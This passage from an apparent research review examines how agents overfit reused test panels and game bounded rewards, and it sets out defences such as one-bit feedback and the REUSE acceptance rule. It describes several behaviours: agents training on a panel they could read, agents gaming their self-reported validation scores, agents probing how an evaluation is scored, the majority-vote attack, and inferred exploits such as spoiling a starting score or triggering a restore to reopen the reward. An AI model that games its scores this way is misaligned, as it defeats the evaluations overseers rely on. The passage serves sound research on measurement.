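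The attacker's progress on the reused panel exceeded its progress on fresh items by 3.24 on average. Mittal and Gupta counted any gap above 1.64 as a success for the attacker, and it succeeded in all 20 runs. The threshold of 1.64 is the budget that the finite-class formula gives for 8,000 models with a maximum loss of 4.605:

2 × 4.605 × √( ln(2 × 8,000/0.05) / (2 × 200) ) = 1.64

The 0.05 in this calculation, which stands for 95% confidence, is an inference from their figure.

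The attack doesn't contradict the formula, because N must count every model the attacker could have reached if the scores had been different, not just the 8,000 or fewer it tried. The formula allows a gap of 3.24 only if N is at least 8 × 10¹⁹.

Mittal and Gupta then repeated the attack while releasing less information.

| What the attacker receives | Average gap | Runs above 1.64 |
|---|---|---|
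| Exact scores on the same panel | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Scores on fresh subsamples | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Scores through the Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One score only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

Fresh subsamples passed the test, but not by much. Their gap of 1.37 is unearned reward, and it is nearly twice the real progress of just over 0.7 in the grid-puzzle experiment.

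Rounding stopped this attacker, but it may not stop others. Changing the answer to one item out of 200 moves the average loss by at most 4.6/200, or 0.023. If the rounding step is much coarser than that, an attacker who makes small changes usually sees the same score. An attacker who makes larger changes might still succeed. Blum and Hardt proved that the majority-vote attack works even when the reported scores are off by up to 1/√n, or about 7% of the range for 200 items.

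Larger panels resisted the attack even with exact scores. The attacker crossed the threshold in all 20 runs on panels of up to 800 items and in none on panels of 3,200 or more, where the same formula gives a threshold of only 0.41. The attacker also never crossed the threshold in 12 runs on full-size grids, where the panel was large compared with the number of queries.

### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

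These attackers were built to fit the panel. In June 2026, Bertran and colleagues asked whether AI agents doing ordinary machine-learning research also end up fitting it. Each agent, called an explorer, was an instance of Claude Opus that edited a training program, trained a model, submitted it for scoring on a hidden panel and tried again, in some cases several hundred times. The eight tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying film reviews and photographs, and modelling language. The panels had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, except for the language-modelling panel, which had 5 million tokens. The researchers measured true performance on a second hidden set, whose scores the explorer never saw.

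On all eight tasks, the scores on the two hidden sets stayed close throughout the search. To find out why, Bertran and colleagues tested the idea from *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that successful models have short descriptions. A second agent read the record of a search and condensed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. The prompt is too short to record the chance features of thousands of panel items, so any gain that depended on them should disappear.

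The reproducers matched or beat 38 of the explorers' 41 new records across the eight tasks, counting anything within 5% as a match. The three failures were all in image classification. Reproducers with an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the 32 tokens did convey the later improvements. In one language-modelling search, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices, and 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its result, but performance dropped sharply at 8 tokens.

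The compression test can't detect mild overfitting because it has a 5% tolerance. For a classifier with 94% accuracy, that is nearly 5 percentage points, more than any gap between panel and true accuracy that Bertran and colleagues report for the classification tasks in their one-bit experiment. The scores on the second hidden set are better evidence that the explorers didn't overfit, and the compression test helps explain why they didn't.

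Compression also gives a weak formal guarantee. Anyone could list all the 32-token prompts before drawing the panel, so the bound for fixed models applies to any model a reproducer builds from one of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a panel of 5,000 items, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The margin is wide because the bound allows for every possible string of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

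### One bit per attempt

In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, explorers given this yes-or-no answer did at least as well on the second hidden set as explorers given full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between quite different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

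One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee. Bertran and colleagues fixed a limit of 50 submissions and 7 records before each run. The first submission always sets a record, so the history up to the seventh record depends only on which 6 of the other 49 submissions set the rest. There are about 14 million ways to choose them. With a panel of 5,000 items, the margin of error is 2.4 percentage points at the first record and 4.7 at the seventh.

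A sharper formula for yes-or-no outcomes narrows the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. The measured gaps between the two hidden sets, 0.0 to 1.9 points, were well within these margins. The margins were also narrow enough to separate the best models from the early ones, which shows that the agents made real progress.

This is a practical way to keep Δ_n small for an agent of very high capacity. Claude Opus could write far more than 14 million training programs, but the feedback can lead it to only about 14 million of them. The argument holds only if the agent has no other information about the panel. Most of the datasets were public, so Claude might have memorized parts of them during its own training. Bertran and colleagues think this had little effect, because the explorers improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model, but they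 accept that only newly collected data would settle the question.

### Giving the agents the panel

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They put the panel's examples and answers where the explorer could read them and told it that its only objective was to maximize its score on the panel. In five of the eight tasks they also shrank the panel, in one case from 5,000 images to 200. Two of those five tasks included wrong labels that rewarded memorization.

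The agents responded by training on the panel. Some fine-tuned their models on its examples, and others mixed the examples into the training data. At 38 of 102 records, the panel score was more than 10% better than the score on the second hidden set. Reproducers, who had no access to the panel and now received prompts of up to 128 tokens, fell short of the explorer's panel score by more than 5% in all 38 cases and in 6 of the other 64. A failure to reproduce is therefore a useful warning of severe overfitting, although each check requires another training run.

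The results differ greatly from those of the earlier runs, but access, instructions and often panel size changed together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. In three tasks, only access and instructions changed, and the agents still trained on the panel, so the behaviour didn't require small panels or wrong labels. Bertran and colleagues didn't report on agents that had the same instructions but could see only scores, a setup closer to that of Mittal and Gupta's attacker.

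### An error budget for every possible history

A self-improving system can also go wrong by accepting changes that don't help. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues traced these false promotions to three sources. Choosing the best of several candidates favours whichever was luckiest on the test panel. Testing over many rounds creates more chances for a lucky result. Later candidates also depend on earlier results from the same panel. Only this third source comes from reusing the panel. The first two would exist even with fresh data in every round, and standard statistical corrections deal with them.

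Their method, REUSE, deals with all three. It compares each candidate with the current system, counting only the items where one passes and the other fails. If the candidate were no better, it would win at most about half of these. REUSE accepts the candidate only if a fair coin would be very unlikely to produce as many wins. The agent sees only which candidate, if any, was accepted.

The main question is how unlikely the wins must be. The designer chooses a total failure probability α, such as 5%, and REUSE divides it among all the comparisons that could ever arise. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

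δ = α × w_t × v_p / ( C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) )

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds ended in an accepted change. Multiplying it by K^p, for the candidate chosen each time, gives the number of possible histories, and one more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)) shrink fast enough for all the shares to add up to no more than α. As with the Ladder, each history fixes its candidates without further reference to the panel, so every comparison is an ordinary valid test. With probability at least 1 − α, every change that REUSE accepts is then a true improvement.

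Suppose α is 5% and there is one candidate per round. The first comparison gets a share of 0.0125. REUSE uses half of each share for the test and half for a running estimate of total progress, so the test's significance level is 0.00625. If the two systems differ on 100 items, the candidate must win 63 of them. In the tenth round, after two accepted changes, the level is about 0.0000005, and the candidate must win 75 of the 100. On a panel of 1,000 items, these are measured gains of 2.6 and 5 percentage points. REUSE will therefore often reject small but real improvements, especially late in a run.

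Sun and colleagues prove that rules of a certain class have to become stricter as a run goes on by constructing an agent that exploits only accept-or-reject decisions. Each of its proposals combines a tiny real improvement with a random feature that makes no difference on average. The agent sizes the improvement so that the system accepts the proposal only if the feature happens to help on the panel, so each acceptance identifies a feature that helps there by chance. At the end, the agent submits a change that consists only of these features. Their chance advantages add up on the panel, as they did in the majority vote, and a rule that has not become strict enough accepts the worthless change.

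### How much harm false promotions do

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-cover classification problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to a machine-learning program in each of 200 rounds. The researchers ran each method 30 times with a panel of 2,000 items and again with 10,000, and measured true performance on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives some of the results for the smaller panel. In the last column, overstatement is the final improvement on the panel minus the true improvement.

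| Rule for accepting a change | False promotions | True improvement (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any gain, starting from one of the four best systems | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Any gain, starting from the current system | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Each test at 5% | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

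The first rule had the highest rate of false promotions, 20.7%. REUSE had none, and again had none among the 317 changes it accepted in further runs with different weights.

But the false promotions did little harm. The second rule accepted almost any apparent gain and was wrong nearly a fifth of the time, yet it finished level with REUSE. The average overstatement was below half a percentage point for every method. With 10,000 items, the second rule still made 71 false promotions, but its overstatement fell to 0.15 points. Presumably, many of the false promotions were changes that made almost no difference.

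The results also provide little evidence about adaptive reuse, the third source of error and the one REUSE was designed to control. The rule that divides 5% equally among 1,600 tests corrects for selection and repetition but not for adaptive reuse, and it still produced no false promotions on either panel. Accepting changes without a proper test was enough to explain the false promotions in this experiment.

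REUSE's real advantage over that rule was its much greater progress on the smaller panel, but its search procedure may account for much of this. In the main experiment, REUSE's agent first improved a draft on 20,000 development examples and submitted it to the panel only when it looked clearly better. The other methods tested their candidates on the panel in every round. When Sun and colleagues ran a version of REUSE that also tested in every round, it accepted 30 changes in 30 runs with the smaller panel, fewer than the 38 under the equal division.

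The guarantee also covers much less improvement than the system achieved. In the further runs with the standard weights, the true improvement averaged 6.38 points, while the total that REUSE could certify averaged 0.74. A designer who needs proof of progress could count only the certified amount.

### Progress that noise alone would produce

Chen and colleagues calculated what a self-improvement loop would report if nothing it tried made any difference. Suppose the loop scores a starting system and 99 proposals on a fixed panel and accepts each proposal that beats the best score so far. If all 100 systems are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the loop accepts 4.2 proposals on average. The reported gain averages 2.5 times the standard error of a single score, although the true gain is zero.

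For a classifier tested on 2,000 items, that standard error is about 1 percentage point, so 99 useless proposals would produce an apparent gain of about 2.5 points. Sun and colleagues' loops could score up to 1,600 candidates, yet the overstatement stayed below half a point. One likely reason is that the candidates were variations on the same program and got mostly the same items right, like the ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared. The loops were also finding real improvements, so chance had less influence on which system won.

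The calculation is useful for checking larger experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spent eight days rewriting its own code. It proposed 99 new versions, ran them on a fixed set of research tasks and graded them on hidden data. The agent proposing the changes saw the numerical grades of earlier versions, without any of the protections described above. The system accepted seven versions, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

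The run accepted seven changes, not many more than the 4.2 expected from noise, and two further runs accepted only two and four. The timing of the seven is more informative, because five came after the first 25 proposals. Noise alone would produce about 1.3 in that period, since new records become rare as the best score rises. The most direct evidence comes from four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final version beat the original on all four, and it matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents gamed their visible scores fell from 55% to 32%.

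Some overfitting may still have occurred late in the run. The hidden grade kept rising after the 47th version, but that version did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of tasks used for selection, which may favour different skills at different times.

*MLE-bench*, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions adapted for AI agents, provides contrary evidence. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which choosing an agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of competitions with a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap to agents gaming the scores they report themselves, much as other agents passed tests they had written themselves, and to their use of the same validation set both to guide the search and to choose the final submission.

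The gap of 9 to 13 points is an upper estimate of the harm from overfitting. Choosing submissions by test score would improve results even if no agent had overfitted, because validation scores are noisy and the choice favours submissions that were lucky on the test set. Still, the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss, and it comes from agents doing ordinary competition work.

### Access, capacity and pressure

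The number of scores per panel item explains part of the difference between the attack and the research agents. Mittal and Gupta's attacker received 40 scores per item. Sun and colleagues' loops scored at most 0.8 candidates per item on the smaller panel, and Bertran and colleagues' explorers typically made fewer than 0.1 submissions per item. Overfitting is still possible with so few scores per item. With 300 submissions and a panel of 5,000 yes-or-no items, the majority vote would gain about 5 percentage points of false accuracy. The explorers didn't try anything like the majority vote while they could see only their scores.

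This restraint may depend on how the agents received their scores. Claude and Qwen read them as text and their weights never changed, so nothing reinforced the behavior that raised a score. An agent trained on its panel reward would be under much more pressure to raise it. In Mittal and Gupta's grid puzzles, signed progress on the panel rewarded only the scheduler, which has little capacity to fit a panel because it just chooses among 32 puzzle families. None of these experiments trained a large network directly on its own panel reward, and such a network would have far more capacity to fit the panel.

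## November 2026: bounded rewards that still came apart from the task

The false-positive budget limits how much reward an agent can get without improving. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested whether a limit on reward keeps an agent on its task, using a different bounded reward that the agent gets for relieving its internal needs. An agent trained with a standard learning algorithm still abandoned the task.

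The agent has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while a pickup or a change to a door empties the matching need. The *drive* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent earns

r = drive before the step − drive after it

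This reward has the same form as signed progress, with the drive in place of the loss. Over an episode (one attempt at the task), the rewards telescope to the starting drive minus the final drive. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and the drive can't fall below zero, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 per episode from its needs.

Metoyer added this reward to the task reward in two small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Success earns up to 1, with a small deduction for slowness. In some runs, an action that otherwise did nothing set all three needs to zero, so an agent that took it at the first step collected the whole 0.75 at once.

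Across four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 71 of 80 runs without this reset action and in 2 of 80 with it. In KeyCorridor, they solved it in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it. The table shows one DoorKey setting in more detail.

| What the agent received | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent on the reset, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 of 20 | no reset |
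| Task and needs reward | 20 of 20 | no reset |
| The same, with a free reset | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| The same, at 0.01 per press | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| The same, at 0.1 per press | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| The same, at 1 per press | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

The needs reward strongly helped the agent learn until the agent could satisfy its needs directly, and then it was worse than no extra reward.

### Solving the task still earned more

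An agent that never solves the task gets no task reward, so its total can't exceed 0.75. In a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps and earns a task reward of 0.976, or about 0.83 after a 1% discount per step. The agent can press the reset first and still collect nearly all of the task reward.

After the experiments, Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task. Wherever the agents had trained with a reset, the best solution he examined earned at least 1.46 and used the reset once or twice. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7 on the same layouts. The policy that earned the most under this reward also solved the task, so the problem was with the learner. With the delusion box, by contrast, a reward-maximizing agent's best policy was to use the box. However, Metoyer's check assumes knowledge of the whole layout, while the agents saw only a 7 × 7 patch around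 them.

The failure was not visible in the needs reward. DoorKey agents with a reset averaged 0.71 to 0.74 per episode, while agents in the settings where every run succeeded without a reset averaged 0.56 to 0.74, so a designer who looked only at this reward might have preferred the agents that failed.

Some agents without a reset developed a different losing habit when their needs grew quickly. When needs grew by 1/30 per step, the agent ended up repeatedly picking up the key in 18 of 20 DoorKey runs. Each pickup relieved one need while the other two stayed high. At 1/20 per step, agents with this habit earned a total of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode from their needs, despite the small gains from each pickup. In KeyCorridor, the habit appeared early in training and then almost disappeared.

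### Why the agents missed the better policy

The agents' choices stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to press the reset. They pressed it on between 6% and 27% of steps, depending on the setting, while choosing evenly among the seven actions would give 14%. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a reset reached the goal at least once. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task before their success declined, so most never learned it.

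Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. An agent acting at random presses the reset about 91 times in 640 steps, which keeps its needs low and earns it most of the 0.75. After that, pressing brings small, immediate rewards, while the goal reward is rare. Within each batch of experience, the learning algorithm also rescales its estimates of how good each action was, so the frequent small rewards may have outweighed the rare large one. The experiments can't isolate the effect of rescaling, because without it the agents failed DoorKey even when they had only the task reward.

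A penalty of 0.1 per press fixed the problem in all 20 runs, although Metoyer had predicted it would do so in only 3. The formula suggests why. If needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, a press made k steps after the last one earns a reward of 3(k/160)², which is 0.012 after 10 steps and 0.105 after 30. The shortest solutions take 9 to 26 steps, so with a penalty of 0.1, a second press on the way to the goal loses more reward than it gains. With a penalty of 0.01, it can still bring a net gain. But the 0.1 penalty slowed learning, with success averaging about 60% over training instead of 90%.

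This remedy requires the designer to know which action is the exploit. The results also come from only two small tasks and one learning algorithm, whose settings barely varied. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random exploration. That setting could matter a great deal for agents that kept acting almost at random.

### A reward found by search

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer ran an automatic search over rewards built from four needs, for new views, pickups, drops, and changes to doors or boxes. Each need has a weight, an amount of relief and a refill rate, so twelve numbers define each reward. Metoyer tried 240 combinations in all, using two search methods, and scored each by how well agents learned two training tasks.

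One method selected a useful reward. Agents trained with it solved DoorKey in all 20 runs, compared with 8 of 20 for agents trained on the task reward alone. On a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had not used, their success averaged 46% over training, compared with 0.4% for the task reward alone.

Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with this reward and a free reset. Before the search began, he had publicly registered the prediction rule that learning should collapse if pressing the reset at the first step would earn a positive amount. The amount was 0.64, and learning collapsed.

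| DoorKey with the searched reward | No reset | Free reset |
|---|---|---|
| Average success over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average needs reward per episode (ceiling 0.640) | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The agents with the reset did worse than agents that had only the task reward, which averaged 0.286 in separate runs. Yet the needs reward of the agents with the reset was higher than without it, and almost at its maximum. The search did not select for rewards that could withstand a reset, because none of its training tasks contained one.

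In both studies, the ceiling limited the size of the false gain, as mathematically guaranteed, but it didn't determine whether the learner would find the false gain before the real one. Lidayan and colleagues had a milder case of the same problem with the car in the valley. When they rewarded changes in the car's distance from the lowest point, the best policy was still to reach the goal, but the bonus didn't help the agent learn to do so. They suspect that the penalties for rolling back discouraged the agent from climbing.

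Putting a ceiling on a quantity also doesn't make it a measure of performance. An agent can have a drive of zero and still be standing in front of a locked door. Signed progress on a sealed panel is better because it bounds an estimate of the true loss. But the order in which an agent finds its gains could matter there too. If a panel's chance features are easier to fit than the subject itself, the agent may use up its false-positive budget before it learns anything.

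### What discounting changes

Without discounting, total signed progress equals the fall in true loss from start to end. Most reinforcement learners discount, however, and multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. Metoyer works out the discounted sum for the drive, and the same algebra applies to a loss. Writing E_t for the loss after t updates, it is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(T−1)r_T = E₀ − (1 − γ)(E₁ + γE₂ + … + γ^(T−2)E_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1)E_T

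The weights on the later losses add up to 1, so the discounted total is the starting loss minus a weighted average of all the later losses. The total still can't exceed the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. But it now depends on the whole path of losses, so an agent that improves early and later forgets everything can finish with a positive total.

Suppose a model alternates between a worse state and a better one, and the difference in loss is D. If it starts in the worse state, its discounted total approaches

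D − γD + γ²D − … = D/(1 + γ)

With γ = 0.99, this is about 0.5D, whereas improving once and staying there earns D. For the forecaster who swings between saying 0.99 and 0.8, D is 0.62 bits. If she starts at 0.99, she earns 0.31 bits by swinging and 0.62 by settling on 0.8. If she starts at 0.8, she earns −0.31 by swinging and zero by staying put. The forget-and-relearn cycle that raised reward under clipped progress therefore earns less here than keeping the better forecast. The discounted total is still poor evidence of learning, because if she starts at 0.99, any even number of swings returns her to that forecast with a positive total.

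The standard correction for discounting, which Lidayan and colleagues also use, multiplies the new state's value by γ. Applied to a loss, it gives

r_t = E_(t−1) − γE_t

The middle terms now cancel again, and the discounted total is E₀ − γ^T E_T. Over a long run the last term shrinks toward zero, so the agent receives about E₀ whatever it does. This suits a bonus that shouldn't change the best policy for the task, but it is useless as the agent's only reward because it gives no lasting reason to learn. An agent whose model stays at a loss of 1 bit also receives 0.01 per step when γ is 0.99, so the undiscounted sum of these corrected rewards can grow forever without any improvement.

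### Worse starting scores and reopened accounts

The telescoping sum starts from a first score and requires an unbroken sequence of scores after it. An agent that can influence the first score or interrupt the sequence can earn reward for improvement that is useless to the designer. The two exploits below are this report's own inferences from the formula.

The first is to make the starting score worse. A forecaster who would otherwise start by giving rain a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and she earns 0.28 by moving to 0.8. If she says 0.99 just before the first measurement, her starting loss is 1.34 bits, and she earns 0.62 for reaching the same final forecast. The theorem still holds because her loss did fall by 0.62 bits after the first measurement, but it doesn't cover anything she did before then.

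A language model that answers the same question twice could do something similar. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model to answer a question, argue against its answer and then answer again. If the reward were for improvement between the two answers, the model could earn it by spoiling the first. Rewarding only the final answer removes that incentive, but the model then gets the same reward whether it keeps a correct answer or discards it and then recovers it. Abbasloo and Cheng found that training for accuracy alone increasingly led to correct answers being discarded and then recovered. In their own design, a correct first answer earns 1. A correct final answer also earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the argument against it were wrong. A model that spoils its first answer can therefore earn at most 2 from its answers, the same as it would have earned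 by being right both times.

The second exploit is to have the account reopened. Suppose training runs in separate episodes, each with its own starting score. The total over all of them is then

total reward = first loss − last loss + the rises in loss between episodes

where the last term counts every rise that happens after one account closes and before the next one opens, less any falls. If someone restores the forecaster's original forecast of 0.5 after each episode, she can earn 0.28 bits for the same lesson every time. After 100 episodes she has earned 28 bits, although her loss is only 0.28 bits lower than when she first started. Software failures could have the same effect on a model that developers restore from an old backup. An agent that could trigger the restoration would have a reason to do so.

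Metoyer's needs reward works this way by design. The needs return to 0.5 at the start of each episode and the agent loses no reward for the increase, so another 0.75 units become available. A failing DoorKey agent went through roughly 3,000 episodes in its 2 million training steps, which would bring it more than 2,000 units. This is reasonable for a game that starts over each time, but it would be a serious flaw in a reward meant to measure what a model had learned over its lifetime.

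The designer can close this gap by using the last score of one episode as the first score of the next, so that any loss in between lowers the agent's reward. Lidayan and colleagues avoid the gap by carrying over their record of the agent's best result from one episode to the next. They also discuss a method by Forbes and colleagues (2024) that cancels all of an episode's bonuses at its last step. They consider this method unsuitable for rewarding information, because what an agent has found out is still valuable after the episode ends.

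### Access to the panel

All these calculations take the scores as given. The theorem assumes that the panel is sealed from the agent, which depends on file permissions, network controls and the integrity of the release system.

Checking the algebra won't reveal a broken seal either. In Metoyer's experiments, the reset sets the needs to zero, which is a permitted value, so the rewards telescope as usual and the total stays below 0.75. Similarly, an agent that overwrote its panel loss with zero would receive exactly its starting loss as reward. The total would be within the limit and the sum correct, even though the model had learned nothing.

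Capable agents may well look for such access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation that July tried to learn how it was scored.

Even a perfectly sealed panel measures only what its designer put in it. Mittal and Gupta warn that their result doesn't show that the panel "captures everything a deployer cares about", or that an agent that satisfies the budget is safe. They consider false assurance the main societal risk of their work.

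The choice of loss can also leave out something important. In one test, rescaling a model's confidence without changing which answer it ranked first altered its log loss but not its accuracy, which depends only on the top-ranked answer and stayed exactly the same in all 20 runs. In the same way, a forecaster who raises her probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.8 in a town where it rains on 80% of days lowers her true loss by 0.13 bits. This helps someone deciding how much to spend on flood insurance, but someone who only wants to know whether to expect rain gets the same answer as before, and it is right equally often.
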